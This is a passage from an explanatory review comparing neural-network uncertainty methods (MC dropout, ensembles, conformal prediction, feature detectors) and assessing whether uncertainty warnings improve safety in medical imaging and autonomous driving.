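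Later work supports the finding about softmax. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared softmax with 18 other scores that need only one pass, using ImageNet classifiers, 77 shifted test sets and three measures, including Traub's. Only one existing score matched softmax or slightly beat it on some of the networks. They did not test dropout or ensembles.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a method more similar to dropout. They changed each image slightly in six ways, such as rotating or blurring it, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. On clean images, this method detected errors less well than softmax confidence. With convolutional networks whose main layers they left unchanged, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

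Kalita and Singh also explain why. A change can flip the label only if the gap between the top two raw scores is at most √2 times the distance the scores move. Softmax confidence already reflects the gap, so the test adds information only if the scores move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same gap. On clean images they hardly did, with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. The inequality also holds when dropout moves the scores, so disagreement between dropout passes should add information only under the same condition, although Kalita and Singh did not test that case.

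### Uncertainty from a single pass

**Last-layer Laplace approximation** treats only the weights in the last layer as uncertain. After ordinary training, it centers a bell curve on their trained values. The more a change to the weights would worsen the fit to the training data, the narrower the curve is in that direction. Each training example adds evidence, so the curve narrows with more data, while dropout's spread doesn't necessarily do so.

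If the raw score in a two-class problem has mean m and variance v, a standard approximation gives a probability of σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)), where σ is the two-class softmax. Suppose a network multiplies a blood measurement x by a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. At x = 2, the ordinary confidence is 88% and the corrected confidence is 84%. If a typing error turns 2 into 20, the ordinary confidence exceeds 99.99%, while the corrected confidence is 96% and barely rises further as x grows. This improves on ordinary ReLU networks, but 96% is still far too confident for a typing error. The earlier layers also stay fixed, so the method gives no warning if they turn an unfamiliar scan into familiar features.

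**Distance-aware networks** are designed to prevent this by keeping different inputs apart. They limit how much each layer can distort distances between inputs, then use an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer, so uncertainty grows as an input's features get farther from those of the training data. The protection can weaken with depth. If each block with a skip connection can shrink distances by up to half, ten blocks could shrink them about a thousandfold. Prediction takes one pass, but the developer has to train the network this way from the start.

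Distance from the training data can also be a poor measure of uncertainty. Slavutsky and Blei trained several distance-aware models on a two-class problem after removing all the examples near the boundary between the classes. Two of the models became more uncertain at the extremes, where the answer was easy, instead of near the boundary.

Slavutsky and Blei's 2025 method changes the prior for each new input. With two classes, each training input and the new input contribute a factor of p(1 − p) to the prior, where p is the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to one class. A setting that predicts 50% for the new input gets a factor of 0.25, and one that predicts 99% gets about 0.01, so this factor favours the first setting by about 25 to 1. If the training labels strongly support one class for the new input, they outweigh this preference. Otherwise, uncertainty rises. A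 second network learns to produce the right distribution over the last layer's weights for each input. It is trained on small random samples of the training data, some of which differ by chance from the full dataset.

In the test with the missing middle, this method gave high uncertainty in the right place. It also had the highest accuracy in six image experiments with distribution shift, though 10% of the training images came from the conditions that dominated the test. The main results on real data are accuracies and prediction errors, which do not show whether the uncertainty estimates were good. Slavutsky and Blei compared the method only with distance-aware methods, so we don't yet know whether it beats dropout or an ensemble.

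**Evidential networks** predict a distribution over the class probabilities, described by a count of imaginary evidence for each class. Large counts mean that the network treats the probabilities as well established. The main criticism is that training does not tie these counts to the amount of real evidence. Suppose half the patients with a certain kind of scan are ill. With counts of 1 and 1, the average training loss is 1.00. With 10 and 10, it is 0.72, and with unlimited counts it is 0.69. The loss falls as the counts grow, whether there were ten such patients or ten million. Developers add a penalty on large counts, but the counts then depend on the strength of the penalty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman published a general version of this criticism in 2022, and it resembles Osband's objection to dropout. Results in practice are also mixed. In Blum's road tests, a related network did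 well on real unknown objects and badly on pasted ones.

### Detectors of unfamiliar features

Another approach doesn't change the classifier, but checks whether its internal features for a new image resemble those for the training images. The Mahalanobis score works this way. In Jaeger's comparison, it did best when the new images were completely different from the training data, such as photographs of objects given to a classifier of house numbers. It did worse than softmax on images of tissue from a new hospital.

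But networks can read unfamiliar images correctly, and Zenk and colleagues found that they also failed on some familiar scans. In Shin and Kim's results with a transformer, the Mahalanobis score, which measures how unfamiliar an image is, detected failures worse than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.423 over their shifted test sets. Softmax confidence averaged 0.854.

Their own detector combines both kinds of information:

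1. Remove the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, because softmax confidence already reflects most of what they reveal about the classes.
2. Measure the distance from what remains to the 100th-nearest training example of the predicted class.
3. Combine this distance with softmax confidence, giving softmax most of the weight.

Shin and Kim's method matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 shifted tests, but the gains were small. AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on the transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on a weaker network. The method takes about 50 microseconds per image, which is negligible even for autonomous driving. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, and they have not yet tested it on medical images.

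### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any trained network but needs a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training.

Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays as healthy, pneumonia or tuberculosis. A clinic has 19 calibration X-rays and wants the network's prediction sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

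1. Score each calibration X-ray as one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
2. Sort the scores and take number (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, counting from the smallest. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new X-ray, list every class with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

If the network gives a new X-ray probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the set contains "healthy" and "pneumonia". If it gives 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the set contains only "healthy". The clinic could refer every patient whose set has more than one answer.

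The guarantee assumes that the new X-ray is exchangeable with the calibration ones, meaning that every order of the 20 X-rays is equally likely. Its score then has the same chance of taking each of the 20 places in the ranking. The set misses the right answer only if the new score comes 19th or 20th, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets, but it applies only to the average across all patients. If 10% of patients are ill, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of healthy patients and 45% of ill ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Calibrating each class separately fixes this if the clinic has enough cases of each disease.

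The counting argument fails with a new scanner, because the new scores are no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If the network gives the correct class a probability below the 0.3 cutoff on 30% of the new X-rays, coverage falls to 70%. The sets may not grow when this happens, because a network that gives a wrong class a high probability produces a set containing only that class.

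Researchers have tried several ways to handle new cases that differ from the calibration cases. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If 20% of the calibration scans but 50% of the new ones come from scanner B, each calibration scan from B counts 2.5 times. This requires some scans from B in the calibration set, and the same image must have the same chance of showing disease in both sets. Gibbs and Candès (2021) instead adjust the allowed miss rate after every case. Starting from 10%, it might fall to 9.1% after a miss or rise to 10.1% after a success, so the long-run miss rate settles near 10%. The method needs the right answer soon after each prediction, so it suits a car predicting where a pedestrian will be in two seconds better than a clinic that waits months for a diagnosis.

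Kalita and Singh offer a weaker guarantee that needs no labels, so a hospital could calibrate the method on its own recent scans. The guarantee limits how often a small change to an image flips a prediction the method has certified as stable, though a stable prediction can still be wrong. The limit held in all 84 of their runs.

Conformal prediction can use dropout's averaged probabilities as its input. Its coverage guarantee is the same with or without dropout, although better probabilities should give smaller prediction sets. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) combined conformal prediction with three networks and 20 dropout passes to classify blood cells. On 3,205 images from 16 new patients, coverage was 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%.

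The small number of patients in the calibration set is more worrying than these small shortfalls. Its 1,282 images came from only about six patients, and cells from one patient are not independent because they share a blood sample and a staining process. If the clinic wanted the guarantee to cover whole patients, it would need at least nine calibration patients for a 90% target. In their abstract, Mehmood and colleagues report 94% accuracy on 2,000 images from another collection but no coverage figure, so the abstract doesn't show whether the prediction sets remained valid there.

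### Can any method separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Some of these methods aim to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which dropout does poorly. Christensen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in ensembles. Their criticisms and those in *Position* (2025) suggest that other methods may do little better, at least for classification.

Jaeger's comparison supports the same conclusion. Mutual information should be the better score for new classes, and average entropy for familiar ones. Average entropy was generally better on familiar images, but mutual information was not better under shift. With a convolutional network and new animal species, mutual information had an AURC of 21.8%, worse than the 17.5% for average entropy.

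A defender of the distinction between the two parts of uncertainty could argue that the estimates are at fault, not the idea. Christensen's arithmetical limit applies below an average entropy of 0.2 bits for five networks but only below 0.02 bits for 50 dropout passes, so it restricts dropout's ability to separate the two parts less than a typical ensemble's. But more passes don't help if they all produce the same error.

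The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty has better support when a network predicts a quantity and learns the noise separately, as in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment. Engineers could test the distinction in a particular product by adding training data, which should lower only the epistemic score, and by blurring familiar images, which should mainly raise the aleatoric score. A score that fails these tests may still be useful for choosing which cases to refer, but it is a poor guide to whether more data would help.

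### Where dropout holds its own

Dropout's clearest advantage is that it requires little beyond an existing network. The table lists what else a manufacturer would need if it had already trained a network with dropout.

| Method | Extra training | Passes per input | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | None | 1 | None |
| MC dropout | None | Often 10 to 50 | None |
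| Deep ensemble of five | Four more networks | 5 | Storage for five networks |
| Last-layer Laplace | None | 1 | One run through the training data |
| Distance-aware or evidential | A new network | 1 | None |
| Feature detector | None | 1 | Stored training features |
| Conformal prediction | None | 1 | Labelled calibration cases |

This matters most when data are scarce. A hospital with 60 scans of a rare disease could not use Shin and Kim's detector as they set it up, because it relies on the 100th-nearest example of that disease. Setting aside a third of the scans for conformal prediction would leave 40 for training. Dropout can produce a score without reserved cases, although the hospital would still need some to choose a threshold. Training with dropout also reduces overfitting, which is more likely with small datasets.

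Methods that need less computation than dropout can also fail. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested a network that sorts brain MRI scans. A separate output trained to predict the network's confidence in one pass collapsed, but the entropy of the dropout passes still worked as an uncertainty estimate. Accuracy was about 98% when the network referred the most uncertain 5% of scans. However, adjusting the temperature of the ordinary softmax cut its calibration error from about 0.07 to 0.02 without repeated passes.

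Dropout and ensembles also work together. An ensemble of three dropout networks did best on Band's American retinal photographs, and Mehmood's blood-cell system has the same basic design. Separate training makes the networks' mistakes less alike, and dropout can improve each network's own predictions. The combination requires three training runs and, with 20 passes per network, 60 passes per image, which would be more practical in a clinic than in a car.

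## Does an uncertainty warning make the clinic or the vehicle safer?

An uncertainty estimate prevents harm only if it crosses a threshold in time and the response to the warning is better than carrying on. There is some evidence about each step, but very little that MC dropout has made a real clinic or vehicle safer. Most clinical studies tested other uncertainty scores, and the driving studies used simulators or stored images.

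### Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, set an uncertainty threshold in advance for networks that outline infected tissue on MRI scans. They trained five networks on 160 patients from one hospital, holding back a different fifth of the patients each time. Each network ran 30 times per scan with a dropout rate of 0.3. For each network, they found the entropy threshold that best separated unreliable outlines (a Dice score below 0.80) from good ones among the held-back patients. The median of the five thresholds was 0.52.

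They then applied this threshold to 50 patients from two other hospitals. It flagged 84.3% of the unreliable outlines, but about one in ten of the outlines it did not flag was unreliable too. No fraction of 50 or fewer patients rounds to 84.3%, so this figure is probably not a simple proportion of patients. The researchers had excluded 18 patients with very small lesions, which a network could easily miss.

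"Best separated" here means the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which may not suit a clinic. Suppose a network gets 100 scans out of 1,000 wrong. One threshold flags 80 of the errors and 180 correct results. A lower one flags 95 of the errors and 405 correct results. The first has the higher sum (80% + 80%, compared with 95% + 55%), but it misses 20 errors instead of five. The lower threshold requires 16 extra reviews for each extra error it finds, which would be worthwhile for a fast-growing cancer.

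Duan and colleagues warn against using the 0.52 threshold with a different scanner maker, type of MRI scan or network without recalibrating it. If a new scanner lowered every score by 0.1, an unreliable outline that used to score 0.60 would score 0.50 and pass. Staff would see fewer warnings and might think the new scanner had improved the results. The Indian retinal photographs in Band's study could have misled a clinic in this way.

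A hospital can track the share of flagged cases without knowing the correct diagnoses, but experts would have to check a random sample of the unflagged cases to find errors among them. If they found no errors in 300 cases, the hospital could be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged cases was below about 1%. It would need a new sample after changing its scanner.

### How doctors respond

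Duan and colleagues also asked nine doctors to review 30 outlines each, half of them with an uncertainty map. The map raised average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and shortened the reviews, with the greatest benefit for the most junior doctors. However, a third of the outlines came from the least accurate group, where a useful map should lower trust, and the average doesn't show whether it did. The study also didn't measure whether the doctors' diagnoses improved. Its uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble of five dropout networks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

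Reader studies of other scores give mixed results. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested a score based on how accurately a network could reconstruct a patient's data. In the user study, medical experts were more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones when they saw which details caused the uncertainty, not just the score.

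In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man, and the largest source of uncertainty was his being listed as a smoker. An oncologist replied that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. A single dropout score would not have led the oncologist to raise this.

Clinicians may also pay little attention to the score. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the display showed a confident AI prediction and 7.69 when it showed an uncertain one. Showing the AI's certainty hardly changed this gap, which was 0.07 without the display and 0.13 with it. These figures don't measure how accurate the diagnoses were.

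*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* did measure diagnostic accuracy, but in only 20 physicians. Ten of them had to judge whether they could trust the AI's suggestions, and their judgements were correct only 61.5% of the time. These ten got 41.5% of the diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the other ten, but the difference was not statistically significant.

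*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* had a more favourable result for suspicious breast masses, but the radiologists saw the AI's certainty only together with a heatmap, so the benefit of showing certainty alone is unknown. Better calibration may not make such displays more useful. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that showing lay people calibrated uncertainty had no significant benefit over showing them the model's uncalibrated confidence.

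Warnings can even do harm if doctors check cases less carefully when they don't see one. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and a doctor who checks every case carefully catches 80 of them. If an uncertainty score flags 60 of the errors, the doctor might catch 57 of those but skim the unflagged cases and catch only 20 of the other 40, for a total of 77. In this example, the score helps only if the doctor catches at least 24 of the 40 unflagged errors.

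This example is hypothetical, but over-reliance on automated advice is well documented. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) found evidence of it in physicians choosing cancer treatments, and cites earlier work in which it persisted among experts and training did not reliably remove it. MC dropout fails to flag some errors, including those on which all the passes agree, and a careful human check matters most for these unflagged errors.

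### Letting the software choose who decides

Software can also accept the AI's answer in some cases and send the rest to a doctor, who need not see the AI's answer. CoDoC, introduced in 2023, is a well-known example. It uses the AI's confidence scores to combine the strengths of AI and radiologists, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. A rule for choosing which cases go to the doctor can be learned from past cases with known diagnoses, by comparing how often the AI and the doctors were right at each level of confidence.

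In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, the AI was uncertain about 20.8% of chest X-rays checked for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. Physicians classified 69.8% of these images correctly, compared with 59.6% for the AI. Sending them to physicians would therefore raise overall accuracy by about two percentage points compared with using the AI alone. These estimates are rough, and their confidence intervals overlap. Uncertainty was based on the AI's own probability, and an image counted as uncertain when that probability lay between 0.357 and 0.643.

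Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, found a larger benefit from adding uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. With uncertainty added, the rule for fluid around the lungs deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same diagnostic performance. A similar system for grading scarring, from the liver study that describes CoDoC, cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. Radiologists recognised the most severe scarring better than the model, which was better at the early stages.

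Pairing doctors with AI does not always make full use of both. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists had an AUROC of 0.830 alone, 0.840 with AI assistance and 0.843 when the AI contributed only in uncertain cases. The AI alone reached 0.859, and a model combining its assessments with the radiologists' reached 0.884. How the two assessments were combined mattered more than limiting the AI to uncertain cases.

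These results come from reader studies and analyses of existing cases. Only a prospective study, which follows new patients while the system is in use, can show whether the warnings reduce missed disease without overloading staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, recommends prospective studies that compare predictions with and without uncertainty and record when doctors override the AI or rely on it too much. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, an earlier review, describes MC dropout's accuracy on medical images as promising but its effect on trust as untested.

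There is also no clear public record of an authorised medical device that uses MC dropout. A device could use it without the public record showing this, because the summaries linked from the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list leave out most of what a manufacturer may submit. One summary, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, describes heart-ultrasound software that reports only results above a confidence threshold, but not how the software calculates confidence.

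### Warnings before a simulated crash

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested whether MC dropout gives a warning before a car crashes. Their network steered a simulated car travelling at around 15 mph, choosing among 200 steering angles directly from camera images. It ran 128 passes on each image and kept up with the simulator's six frames a second on a desktop computer.

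Mutual information was the best warning signal. It separated unsafe steering angles from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.77 on 200 images that the researchers labelled by hand. They also reported when mutual information first crossed a threshold before each of five crashes, and when it reached its clearest peak.

| Crash | First warning, seconds before | Clearest peak, seconds before |
| --- | --- | --- |
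| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Three seconds is ample time to stop at 15 mph. The car would travel 20 metres in that time, and it needs only about 3 metres to stop at the braking rate used earlier. At 30 metres per second, it would travel 90 metres and need 64 metres to stop. The researchers planned to test higher speeds later.

False alarms are a bigger problem. With a threshold chosen for warnings about three seconds ahead, mutual information flagged 73% of the moments before a crash but also 28% of normal ones. If that 28% rate held for every frame, the car would get about 6,000 false warnings an hour. This many false alarms would also make the first-warning times less impressive, since several seconds of normal driving would often contain a warning.

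*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) went further and made the car respond to uncertainty warnings. The study used a more realistic simulator and compared MC dropout with mean-field variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Its main measure of confidence was the share of sampled networks that chose nearly the same steering angle as the controller. This share is low when half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a case in which the average angle would take the car straight into the obstacle.

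The car had three levels of response:

1. If the mutual information was above 0.45 but the share was still at least 70%, the car slowed down.
2. If the share was below 70%, it slowed down and alerted the operator.
3. If the share was below 60%, it braked and asked the operator to take over.

In unfamiliar conditions, this system raised the probability of avoiding a stationary vehicle from 0.00 to 0.90. In familiar conditions, the car remained safe and issued no takeover requests to the operator. This is the best evidence here that uncertainty estimates can prevent a crash, but the system used variational inference, not dropout.

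The researchers tested how safely a model using dropout steered a car around a roundabout without the warning system. It was the only method with a perfect score in the weather it had trained in. Its probability of driving safely was 0.87 across several conditions without rain, and 0.58 when rain was included. If a third of the runs were in rain, these figures would imply that it failed every rainy run. The test does not show whether the model's uncertainty rose in time to stop the car.

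### Recognising night, rain and snow

A monitor can also check whether a car has left the conditions its manufacturer designed it for. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) used MC dropout for this at ZF, a German car-parts supplier. They trained networks to label the pixels of road images taken by day or in clear weather, then added dropout at a rate of 0.2 and ran five passes per image.

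For each pixel, they count how many passes choose each class. If sᵢ is the share of passes that choose class i, the uncertainty is

1 − exp(largest sᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ), summed over the classes that at least one pass chose

The uncertainty is 0 if all five passes agree, 0.35 if one disagrees, and 0.45 if two choose the same other class. The score therefore depends mostly on whether there is any disagreement. It also ignores the probabilities, so a pixel scores 0 when all five passes choose the same class, even if each gives that class a probability of only 51%.

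Each image's score is the average over all its pixels. The score's rank correlation with the network's error was 0.68 by day and 0.74 in clear weather, compared with 0.77 at night, 0.68 at dawn, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow, so it ranked images about as well when conditions changed. But averaging would hide a missed pedestrian, so the method is better suited to detecting poor conditions than individual hazards.

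To save time, Vogt and colleagues also tried running one pass on each of several successive frames instead of several passes on one frame. With nine frames, this raised the average uncertainty from 0.035 to 0.065, and to 0.118 at a lower frame rate. With this method, part of the score comes from movement in the scene, so a threshold that suits slow traffic might cause false alarms on a motorway.

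The driving study proposes using several uncertainty thresholds to decide when to notify the driver, slow the car or move it to a safe state. But it did not test a threshold or any of these responses, or measure false alarms. Its claim that the method guarantees the expected performance is too strong, because a correlation of about 0.7 leaves room for many images with poor results but low uncertainty. The tests on stored images don't show that any vehicle on the road uses the method.

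### The dangers of the fallback

Every response to a warning has risks. Slowing down is usually the mildest response, but slowing suddenly on a motorway can surprise the drivers behind. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance, and stopping on a railway crossing could be worse than driving on. Pulling over is often safer, but the car must find a clear space using the same perception system that triggered the warning.

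Handing control to a human takes time and requires the driver to be paying attention. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End-to-End Control* (2018) proposes using dropout uncertainty to blend the model's steering with a human's, which could make the handover less abrupt. Blending would not have helped the operator in Tempe, who was not watching the road.

A car therefore needs different responses for different places and kinds of warning. When uncertainty rises gradually as snow begins, the car has time to reach the next exit. If it suddenly becomes uncertain about something directly ahead, it may have to brake at once.

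### How much credit a safety case can give

Suppose a car's perception system makes one dangerous miss per 10,000 hours, and a dropout monitor catches 90% of misses in tests. A manufacturer that claims a tenfold reduction, to 0.1 uncaught dangerous misses per 10,000 hours, is assuming that the monitor catches the same share of every kind of miss.

Now suppose that all the passes agree in half of the misses. The monitor catches none of those, and 90% of the others. The remaining rate is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 per 10,000 hours, so the monitor has not even halved the danger. In general, if a share s of the misses is invisible to the monitor and it catches a share c of the rest, the fraction that remains is

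s + (1 − s)(1 − c)

Even a monitor that caught every visible miss would leave the share s.

A safety case should therefore credit the monitor with the share of all dangerous misses that it catches in time, which is 45% in this example. The mix of test cases can greatly distort that figure. If the dropout passes agreed in only 10% of the misses in staged tests, the monitor would catch 81% of those misses, far more than it would on the road. Road testing alone is too slow to establish the rate of uncaught misses. To be 95% confident that this rate was below 0.1 per 10,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of driving without an uncaught miss.

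False alarms can also cause crashes. Over a million hours, the monitor would prevent 45 of the 100 dangerous misses. If it made the car stop unnecessarily once an hour, and one in 10,000 such stops caused a crash, it would cause 100 crashes. With one unnecessary stop per 100 hours, it would cause only one.

A monitor is more trustworthy if it doesn't share the main network's blind spots. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) groups monitors by whether they check the network's input, its internal signals or its output. MC dropout uses the outputs of repeated passes through the same trained network, so a feature that the network never learned to recognise is usually missing from every pass. A separate monitor that checks the camera image could detect an unusual scene, but glare might make it fail too.

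Radar has different weaknesses. If it caught 80% of the misses that the dropout monitor didn't catch, the rate would fall from 0.55 to 0.11 per 10,000 hours. The manufacturer would have to measure that 80% on those misses, because radar may be worse at detecting them than obstacles in general.
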